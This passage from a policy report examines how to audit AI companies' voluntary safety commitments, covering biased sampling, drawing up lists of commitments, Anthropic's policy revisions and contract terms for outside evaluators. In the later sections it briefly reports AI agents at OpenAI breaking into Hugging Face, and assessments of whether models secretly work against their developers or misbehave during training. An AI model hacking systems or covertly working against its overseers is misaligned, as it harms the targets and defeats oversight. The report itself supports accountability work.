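| How much likelier a kept commitment is to be selected than a broken one, if ρ = 0.1 | 1.7 times | 3.3 times |

With ρ at 0.1, the check of 20 out of 148 would report about 72 per cent instead of 60, and the check of 20 out of 469 about 83 per cent. The longer list roughly doubles the error only if ρ is the same for both lists, and the last two rows show how much that assumes. On the longer list, ρ would be only 0.17 even if the selector picked nothing but kept commitments, so 0.1 represents quite determined cherry-picking. If kept commitments were 1.7 times as likely as broken ones to be selected on both lists, the error would be 12 points on both.

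A random draw of 20 would typically miss by 10 or 11 points, almost as much as the biased selection from the shorter list. But random samples overestimate as often as they underestimate, their errors shrink as the sample grows, and the auditor can estimate the likely size of those errors. An error that comes from a selector's preferences has none of these properties.

### Which way the error runs

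Selecting commitments for importance can raise or lower the result. Companies may work harder on the pledges they expect people to watch, but a host may put forward the hardest or most contested promises because it wants progress on them. Among the 20 commitments from the 2025 G7 summit, the three with the lowest scores concerned a roadmap for critical minerals markets, help for countries in debt, and a common understanding of how governments persecute their critics abroad. Without these three, the average would have been 86 per cent instead of 80, by van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's published figures, though the full list of commitments may have been just as hard.

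Selecting commitments because they are easy to verify probably makes the result too favourable in most cases, because the easiest evidence to find is what companies were willing to publish. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and all but Apple listed uses for which their models were not appropriate. Only five published the results of safety evaluations, and only five published the results of the adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) they had used to judge whether a model was fit for release. All four indicators belong to the same commitment, on public reporting. Checking only the indicators on capabilities and inappropriate uses would show 97 per cent compliance, while checking only the two on testing would show 31 per cent.

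Still, a promise can be easy to check but hard to keep. For example, an outsider can find out in an afternoon whether a company published its safety evaluations. An auditor who concentrates on promises of this kind could underestimate the overall compliance rate. Companies may also keep more of their hard-to-verify promises than it appears, since a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it.

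The effect of vague promises depends mostly on how the assessor reads them. In one sentence of the White House commitments, companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content), advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues call all four promises exceptionally broad. They gave twelve companies the point for safety research, eleven the point for protecting children and ten the point for privacy. They gave only two the point for trust and safety teams, because for that point they wanted evidence that the team had resources or authority.

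If an auditor left out these four promises as too vague to assess, the overall average would change by less than half a point. Reading them differently would matter more. The overall average would be 45 per cent if an assessor gave no company any credit for the four, and 59 per cent if every company got full credit. Excluding vague promises could therefore raise or lower a score, depending on how the assessor would have read them. It removes the part of the score that depends most on the assessor, but it also leaves promises that the company chose to make unassessed.

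Non-response is more likely to make the result too favourable than too harsh, because a company with little to show has less reason to answer. On Wang and colleagues' scores, the six companies that replied to *MIT Technology Review* average 74 per cent, while all seven it asked average 69. A survey that measured the same things would therefore have come out 5 points higher because one company didn't reply. A company may also stay silent for legal reasons, though, so the direction of the error isn't certain.

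These effects can cancel out. If the host favours difficult promises and companies work harder on whatever the host favours, the resulting figure could be close to the truth. But nobody would be able to tell from the figure, and there is no reason to expect the effects to cancel out again next year.

### Why the usual margin of error does not apply

Suppose an auditor checks 20 of 148 commitments and finds that the company kept 16. The textbook formula for a random sample gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the auditor might report with 95 per cent confidence that overall compliance is between 64 and 96 per cent. This would be roughly right if the auditor had picked the 20 at random, because about 95 in 100 such samples would give a range that contains the true rate.

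The guarantee comes entirely from the random draw, which makes ρ zero on average and keeps it small. When people choose the commitments, there is no reason to expect ρ to average zero, and choosing again by the same criteria would produce much the same error. The formula uses only the number of commitments checked, the length of the list and the share kept, so it gives 16 points whether the auditor drew the commitments at random or the company supplied them.

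When selection is biased, a larger sample can mislead more, because it narrows the range around a wrong figure. In the earlier list of 148 commitments, the true rate is 60 per cent, and kept commitments are 1.7 times as likely to be selected. An auditor who checks 20 would find that about 72 per cent were kept, with a textbook range of 54 to 91 per cent, which includes the true rate. If the auditor checked 60 chosen in the same way, the result would still be about 72 per cent, but the range would narrow to between 64 and 81 per cent and exclude the true rate.

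This has happened in practice with much larger samples. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey, which recruited people through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round overestimated it by 14 points. An Axios and Ipsos survey had only about 1,000 responses per round, but it recruited people from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. Its error was about 4 points, and its stated range included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

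Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ because the official counts supplied the true rate, subject to some reporting delays. They found that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. This was partly because people without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated and to be in the survey, and the survey's weighting did not correct for education.

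Lists of commitments are short, so the damage is smaller. With ρ at 0.1, checking 20 of 148 commitments is about as accurate as a random draw of 14. Auditors should worry more that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. A biased measure can still show the trend if its bias stays constant, but the survey's bias did not. A scorecard that uses the same selection criteria every year could show compliance rising only because the criteria have come to match more closely what companies do well.

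A margin of error also cannot cover commitments that had no chance of selection, such as promises the selectors ruled out at the start because they were vague or left no public trace. Under an older PCAOB rule, every item in the population should have an opportunity to be in the sample.

### What remains certain

A partial check sets limits on the overall compliance rate, however the auditor chose the sample. If an auditor checks 20 of a company's 148 commitments and finds that it kept 16 and broke four, the company kept at least 16 of the 148 (if it broke every unchecked commitment) and at most 144 (if it kept them all). Its overall compliance rate is therefore between 11 and 97 per cent.

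The width of the range equals the share of the list that the auditor did not check, here 86 per cent. If the auditor checked 20 commitments on a list of 469 and found 16 kept, the range would run from 3 to 99 per cent. The auditor would have to check 119 commitments on the list of 148 to narrow the range to 20 percentage points. The two partial checks of the White House commitments give ranges of 27 to 91 per cent and 4 to 87 per cent. Both necessarily contain the actual figure of 53 per cent, but they are too wide to be much use to a reader.

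The same arithmetic works for scores with partial credit, such as those of the G7 Research Group. The group's average score for 20 of the 148 commitments was 80 per cent, so the average for all 148 could be anywhere between 11 and 97 per cent.

Anyone who wants a narrower range has to assume something about the unchecked commitments, and can state that assumption openly. If an auditor has reason to think the company kept between 40 and 90 per cent of them, the overall rate is between 45 and 89 per cent. A reader who finds 40 per cent too generous can substitute another number and recalculate the range, which isn't possible with a margin of error whose assumption is buried in a formula.

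These ranges are so wide because they apply to the whole list. A prioritised sample is much better evidence about the commitments in it. The 2025 G7 sample had 160 scores, one for each of eight members on each of 20 commitments. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen recorded full compliance in 106 of them, partial compliance in 45 and non-compliance in 9. The accuracy of those findings depends on the evidence for each score, not on how the group chose the 20 commitments.

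A single finding can also refute a general claim. One well-documented breach disproves a company's claim that it keeps all its promises, even if a hostile journalist went looking for the breach, and one kept promise disproves the claim that a company keeps none.

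## Drawing up the full list of commitments

The auditor of an AI company usually has to draw up the list of commitments. The auditor has to do this before checking any of them, because an auditor who already knows which promises the company broke can change the result by deciding what counts as a promise.

### Collecting the texts

A company's promises are scattered across joint pledges, its safety framework, reports on individual models, blog posts and letters to officials. The auditor first chooses a period, such as a calendar year, and then collects every text containing a promise that was in force at any time during it. The auditor also needs to save a dated copy of each text, because Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or place them several layers down.

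Some companies make this easier. Anthropic (2026) keeps a page with all eight versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to May 2026. It also provides marked-up comparisons with the previous version for four of them. It has no comparison for version 3.0, the most thorough rewrite, so an auditor has to compare that wording by hand.

The Seoul commitments, which the UK government published, have eight numbered paragraphs. An auditor who lists only these will miss eight practices that the companies affirm earlier in the text, such as protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. These practices largely repeat the White House commitments, so listing them separately for a company that signed both pledges would count most of them twice. The G7 Research Group does count a repeated promise again each year, because leaders have renewed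 it, but for one company over one period it makes more sense to list the promise once and note every text that contains it.

### What counts as a commitment

The G7 Research Group applies five tests to each statement in a summit document:

- It must be discrete, with an action or goal of its own.
- It must be precise enough to measure. "Prosperity" alone is too general, but "growth" passes because economists measure it.
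- It must bind the members politically. "We will", "we pledge" and "we intend" count, while "we welcome" and "we note" do not.
- It must concern the future, although a promise to continue doing something qualifies.
- The leaders must have agreed it collectively, and it must commit them to act themselves or through a body they control.

The tests for discreteness, precision and future action apply to companies almost unchanged. The collective test needs to be replaced by a test of whether someone with authority to speak for the company made the promise, and whether the promise concerns the company's own conduct. For a joint pledge, the auditor also has to establish that the company signed it. Nobody has established that any company signed the Dumfries House Principles, so they don't yet belong on any company's list.

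It matters whose conduct a statement concerns in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One table lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thinks every frontier model developer should do. The G7 group generally treats "should" as a promise in summit documents. Applying that rule to the industry column would be a mistake, because Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

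The test for binding language is harder to apply to companies, which often write that they "aim", "strive" or "expect" to do something. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for its safety work, as "not hard commitments", but it promises to report whether it meets them. The promise to report belongs on the list. The auditor could leave the goals off because of Anthropic's description, but some of them also appear under the words "We will" in Anthropic's own column of the table, and a footnote calls that column a summary of commitments. Either reading is defensible, so the auditor should record which one the list follows.

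### Splitting compound promises

Many sentences contain several promises. Under the G7 group's rules, "and" usually divides a sentence into separate commitments, unless the parts are very similar. "Or" does not divide it, because doing either thing would fulfil the commitment. A list after "including" doesn't automatically create new commitments either. For example, the group counts a promise to tackle terrorist financing, including seven named sources of it, as one commitment.

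The rules are less clear when several actions serve one goal. The group's example is a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and alternative sources. The group generally counts one goal as one commitment, but it counts this pledge as two because each action is measurable. Its totals also vary slightly. The final report on the 2025 summit gives 148 commitments, while Kirton gives 150 in the manual.

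Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments shows how much such choices can matter. In it, companies promise to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to assess whether their models have crossed them. Four further statements, all worded with "should", concern how companies set and explain the thresholds. Suppose a company has published thresholds and tests every model against them, but has done nothing else listed in the paragraph.

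| Promise in paragraph II | What the company did | Six-item list | Two-item list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Published them | Kept | Kept |
| Assess whether models have crossed them, including how close they are | Tested every model | Kept | Kept |
| Define the thresholds with input from trusted actors | Consulted nobody | Broken | Not an item |
| Align them with relevant international agreements | Its government has joined none | Not applicable | Not an item |
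| Explain how it decided on them | Gave no explanation | Broken | Not an item |
| Give specific examples of intolerable risk | Gave none | Broken | Not an item |
| **Compliance rate** | | **2 of 5 (40%)** | **2 of 2 (100%)** |

The six-item list follows the G7 group's usual rules: "should" counts as a promise, "and" separates the explanation from the examples, and "including" keeps the two kinds of assessment together. The two-item list relies on the drafters' use of "will" for the first two promises and "should" for the rest. The G7 manual partly supports this distinction, since it warns that "should" may not imply a promise in the passive voice, as in "should be defined". An auditor could also use the two-item list but count the first promise as kept only if the company followed all the applicable "should" statements, which would make the rate 50 per cent.

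The effect is smaller in a longer list but does not disappear. If the company had ten other commitments and kept five, its overall rate would be 47 per cent with the six-item split and 58 per cent with the two-item split. The auditor should settle the splitting rules in advance, apply them to every text, and keep each item under its original paragraph so readers can regroup them.

### Vague and trivial promises

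A strict test for precision removes vague promises from the list, which rewards companies for writing vaguely. In paragraph V of the Seoul commitments, for example, companies promise to "continually invest" in their ability to carry out the earlier paragraphs, without naming an amount. An auditor could interpret this as requiring a company to assign at least some staff or money to the work during the year. If the auditor can't defend any minimum interpretation, the promise should go into a published annex of promises too vague to check, so that a reader who learns that a company kept 25 of 28 checkable commitments also learns about the 12 others it made.

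Counting every item equally causes a different problem. In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, and a company can keep this promise by stating that it involves no outsiders. In paragraph IV, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Each promise could be one item on the list, but breaking the one in paragraph IV could be far more dangerous.

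Kirton grades G7 commitments by their verbs, high for promises to do more than before and low for promises to continue. This works badly for safety promises. Anthropic's pledge to maintain its existing protections against AI help with chemical and biological weapons would get a low grade, although abandoning them could lead to many deaths. Auditors should instead label each commitment by the harm that a breach could cause, and do so before checking any of them.

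### Conditions and promises that do not apply

Each item also needs its deadline, its conditions and exceptions, and the models it covers. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A company that joined after the summit could not have met that deadline. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. An auditor who omits the exception could wrongly record a breach.

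The same promises can cover different models from one version to the next. In July 2023, the White House commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A new model more powerful than its maker's previous best but less powerful than the industry's would therefore fall only under the September version.

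If a promise does not apply to a company, it should not count as kept. Counting such promises as kept raised Wang and colleagues' average for marking AI-generated content from 84 to 92 per cent.

It also raised individual companies' overall scores. Cohere, which had no audio or image models, received 13 of 30 points, or 43 per cent. Without the four points for content marking, it would have 9 of 26, or 35 per cent. Its rank could also fall, since companies that make image models would keep their points.

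The auditor should make this decision for each indicator, not for a whole commitment. Three of the four indicators concern marking audio, marking images, and tools for detecting a company's own output, none of which Cohere needed. The fourth concerns working with other companies and standards bodies on a technical framework. Cohere could do that without an image model, so the auditor should look for evidence that it did.

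Conditional promises need a separate label, "not triggered", for when the condition has not been met. If a company pledges to pause development if safeguards fall behind, and the safeguards keep up, the auditor should use this label rather than count the pledge as kept. The auditor should also note who decided that the condition had not been met. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

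### Withdrawn and reworded promises

Two weeks after that judgement, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the threshold. It had previously promised that once a model crossed the threshold, it would write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company no longer makes this promise.

Another change in the rewrite attracted more attention. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. This commitment always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. From 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

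Version 3.0 has no general pledge to pause, but Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence of a significant lead over competitors but cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The other is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, and its own safety measures are weaker than theirs.

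In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had shifted their priorities towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more advanced models alone. The policy adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine the pace of development.

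Critics objected mainly that people had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that breaking it will make future promises harder to believe, though he credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to answer for having made the promise. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that the new commitments allow much more outside verification.

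Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies. On balance, though, they prefer an open change to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards.

An auditor who started in June 2026 from Anthropic's current policy, version 3.3, would find no general pledge to pause. The company could keep every commitment in that version and score 100 per cent, and the report would omit its most discussed promise. Calling the pledge broken could be unfair, because Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher capability levels that concerned it, but an auditor does not have to settle that question to see that the list is incomplete.

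Withdrawn promises need a separate category. Each stays on the list with its original wording, the dates it was in force, any replacement, and the company's reasons for withdrawing it. The auditor judges conduct before the withdrawal by the original wording, so a company cannot erase a breach by deleting the promise afterwards. If nothing triggered the promise while it was in force, it is left out of the compliance rate, but the report gives the number of withdrawn promises beside that rate. For example, if a company starts the year with 20 commitments, withdraws the five hardest before they apply, and fulfils the other 15, the report gives the result as "15 of 15 kept, five withdrawn", because "100 per cent" alone would leave out the withdrawals.

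Small changes in wording can matter too. Anthropic once completed its model tests three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. The next version of the policy, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months. The company disclosed both facts, but an auditor who had only the new text would conclude that the tests were early. The list should contain both the three-month promise, which Anthropic broke, and the six-month promise that replaced it.

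A company may also remove a goal because it has completed it. In April 2026, Anthropic took the goal of launching ambitious security research projects off its roadmap because it had launched them. If this goal had been a commitment, an audit of the current text would have missed a promise that the company kept.

A promise that a company withdraws from one document may remain in another. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, including the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. It is debatable whether that promise still binds the company, because the signatories also agreed that their approaches might evolve, provided they explained the changes publicly. The promise in paragraph IV and the promise to explain changes both belong on the list, and Anthropic's announcement in February is good evidence that it kept the second.

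### Freezing the list

Before the list is final, a second person should split some of the texts into separate commitments without seeing the first person's work. Where the two disagree, they can clarify the rules and apply them again to the whole list. The auditor then publishes the list with its date, the splitting rules and the saved texts.

From then on, the list should stay fixed. If the company rewrites a policy during the audit, the auditor records the change but still judges earlier conduct by the earlier text. If someone finds a promise the auditor missed, the auditor adds it to a dated addendum and reports the results with and without it. Publishing the list early gives the company time to repair some failures, but it doesn't reveal which items the auditor will check.

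## Agreeing the scope and terms with the developer

An auditor can draw up a list of commitments from public documents, but checking many of them requires test logs, security records and information about decisions that only the company can provide. The company will want a contract before it opens its files. The terms can make the audit selective despite the list, for example by limiting it to certain models or by giving the company a veto over the report.

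Outsiders seldom see the terms that developers and assessors agree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. More details than usual came out in autumn 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a software company, in July. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in October that METR had started work, and OpenAI named four assessors in November.

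### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
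2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The accord leaves almost everything about the external audit to the companies. It does not define independence or the qualifications an auditor needs. It has no rules on what the auditor must test, which methods to use, or what to report, and it does not require a company to publish the results. The National Law Review finds these gaps understandable in a short voluntary text but considers them the accord's main weakness.

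The third layer also covers only a company's controls, which are a small part of what most companies have promised. An auditor could confirm that Larkmoor's monitoring software works without checking whether Larkmoor gave outside testers their four weeks or reported serious incidents to the government within 15 days.

OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against the company. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

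This work could uncover serious dangers. But as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if all four reports are favourable, the public will not know what share of its promises OpenAI has kept.

### Who sets the scope

A company has some good reasons to want to set the scope itself. It knows which records exist and which subjects are too sensitive to show an outsider, and a narrow scope costs less. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm the company's safety claims or provide more evidence for them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company also published four areas and seven principles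 to which it wanted assessors to work. Testing a company's claims is useful, but a company is unlikely to make claims about the promises it has broken.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the company's safety framework as the scope. The reviewer assesses whether the company follows the framework, not whether the framework is good enough. This makes it harder for the company to leave out an awkward part, because anyone can compare the review with the published framework. However, an audit of commitments with this scope may miss promises the company made elsewhere, such as in the White House commitments.

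In more ambitious reviews of this kind, the reviewer first turns the framework into a list of controls and then checks whether the company has put each one in place. Whoever writes that list can affect the result as much as whoever splits compound promises into separate items. If the company writes the list, it might reduce a demanding paragraph to one easy control.

Brundage and colleagues want a much wider scope. They recommend that auditors cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, auditors would verify the company's claims and judge its conduct against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They also think auditors should assess the whole company, because testing one model can miss risks that come from how the company makes decisions. Auditors would define their own criteria instead of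 validating methods the company had already selected.

Many of the people who wrote these recommendations work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies. They could benefit from a larger market for audits, although the strict independence rules they propose would also constrain them.

OpenAI's agreement with METR is a compromise in which OpenAI chose the training run and METR sets its own priorities within it. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. METR's freedom to set priorities makes its findings about that run more credible, but they will not show whether other runs had worse problems.

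The best scope for an audit of voluntary commitments is the company's whole list of commitments. The contract should identify the list by its date and let the auditor choose which items to check. If the company won't allow checks on some commitments, it should name them before the auditor selects anything, and the auditor should publish the exclusions. A company with 40 commitments that excludes the four on protecting model weights can then have the other 36 audited, and readers will be able to see that the audit didn't cover all 40.

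Objections made after the selection distort the result more. Suppose the company kept 24 of its 40 commitments, or 60 per cent, and the auditor draws ten at random. On average, the auditor will find that the company kept six. Now suppose the contract lets the company reject two of the ten on security grounds, and the auditor draws replacements at random. If the company rejects two that it broke, the auditor will find on average that it kept about 7.2 of the ten, or 72 per cent, which is 12 percentage points above the true rate.

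The contract can remove most of this advantage without forcing the company to reveal secrets. The company may still object to an item, but it must give its reason in writing, and the auditor keeps the item in the sample, labelled "withheld". In the same example, the auditor would report six commitments kept, two broken and two withheld. Readers would know that the company kept between 60 and 80 per cent of the sampled commitments, and could decide how suspicious the withheld items are.

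The auditor also needs some freedom to follow up on unexpected findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge. This makes sense if, for example, an interview about one promise reveals a breach of another. But an auditor who adds a commitment because it appears to have been broken is also selecting on the result, this time against the company. The report should include such findings but leave them out of the compliance rate for the random sample.

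A company can also influence the result by choosing when the audit happens. In the least demanding approach that Homewood and colleagues describe, reviews are ad hoc, so a company could commission one just after tidying up its records. For the two more demanding approaches, they suggest a review every 12 months. A company can still prepare for a scheduled review, but if the audit covers the whole year, last-minute improvements can't hide what happened earlier.

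### Who appoints and pays the auditor

At present, the companies choose who assesses them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, notes that experts consider this a threat to the evaluators' independence. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company that wants a favourable report can look for an auditor known to be lenient.

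Companies need some say in who gets access to their secrets. Homewood and colleagues think a company can reasonably vet reviewers much as it vets new staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI because it can often approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Vetting could be harmless or a way to exclude tough critics, depending on the grounds for rejection the contract allows. A sensible rule would let the company reject a person for a specific security reason, which it must give to the auditing organisation, but not for what that person has published.

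The kind of organisation that does the audit also matters. Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, organisations that evaluate AI models, consultancies, specialist AI auditors, security auditors and law firms. Their minimal approach uses one of the Big Four accounting firms, and their more demanding approaches add an evaluation firm or other experts. An accounting firm knows how to trace a claim back to records, but may not be able to tell a thorough test for biological risks from a superficial one.

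Financial ties can also be less obvious than a fee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The refusal may suggest independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the offer.

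Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors and companies disclose their financial relationships, and that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods before people move between a company and its auditor, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

The best evidence on such alternatives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluting plants there had to submit yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For 233 plants, picked at random, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a separate team to repeat some of the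 measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their emissions, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

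Random assignment would be harder in AI, where few organisations have the necessary skills and some of them already work for the companies. But even with three or four qualified auditors, random assignment would stop a company from rewarding a lenient one with next year's contract. This would achieve little if the auditor could still sell the company other services, so the rules would have to cover those too.

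Paying auditors centrally requires only a fund and someone independent to run it. The signatories of the White House Accord have already agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could each pay into a common fund for audits. But if the companies controlled the fund together, they might all prefer an undemanding auditor.

Repeat checks would transfer most easily, because a single auditor can arrange them in a contract. A second team could check a random tenth of the verdicts from the same records, without seeing the first team's conclusions. However, judgements about promises are harder to repeat than pollution readings. Two assessors may disagree because of vague wording rather than leniency, as Wang and colleagues found with their own scores.

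Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants for breaking the law. Better audits of voluntary commitments would tell the public more, but they might have less effect on companies' conduct than the better audits in Gujarat had on plants' emissions.

### Access and security

Companies worry most about leaks, because an auditor may learn how a company protects its model weights, how it trains its models or when it plans to release the next one. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The danger is therefore real, but the figure doesn't measure how likely an audit is to cause such an incident, since most of the third parties may have had nothing to do with audits.

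Other industries with valuable secrets manage the risk and still have audits. A company can log every file the auditor opens, keep sensitive documents in a supervised reading room, and give each team member access only to what they need. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the team see certain information, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Measures like these restrict what the auditor can take away, which harms an audit much less than restricting what the auditor can look at.

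Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to quite different terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, data and model versions relevant to four agreed claims |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
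| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |

Anthropic's exclusions are easier to assess because it named them in advance. An auditor rarely needs to know a model's architecture to find out whether the company tested it on time. Customer data could matter more, for instance if the company promised to act against customers who misuse its models. OpenAI's are broader because it can decide on them as the work proceeds. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to conceal information merely because it was unfavourable. But an assessor who hasn't seen a document can't easily judge the reason for withholding it. A neutral person whom both sides trust could read the document and settle such disputes.

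Limits on which models and periods the auditor can examine need particular care. Apollo's access covers specific models and evaluation periods, which is reasonable for research into how models behave, but the same limits could hide breaches in a compliance audit. If Larkmoor's contract had covered only the three models Larkmoor tested for whether they would help with biological weapons, the auditor would have had no right to ask about the other two.

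Access is also of little use if auditors don't have enough time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones, they at first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. A contract should therefore set a minimum period of access and extend it if the company provides records late.

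Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence into four kinds: how a company says it governs itself, what its internal procedures are, how staff carry them out, and what its technical systems show. Their least demanding review uses only the first kind, which includes organisation charts and public statements. Such evidence might be enough to check whether a company has a safety committee, but not whether the committee ever delayed a release. If the contract allows only this evidence, the auditor will find many commitments not determinable, however fairly it chose them. Brundage and colleagues likewise propose levels of assurance for audits, with lower levels for audits that rely more on the company's word.

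### Whether staff can speak freely

Staff can tell an auditor about problems that no document records. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about compliance problems they have not shared with senior management, but also warn that employees may censor themselves. If the company picks the people an auditor may interview, it can choose those least likely to know about a breach or to mention it.

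OpenAI selects which staff Apollo's researchers may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

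Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule has some justification, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is an important protection, but employees may still hold back remarks that they know could go to the company for confirmation.

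These terms drew extra attention because OpenAI had recently (around the start of October 2026) dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers.

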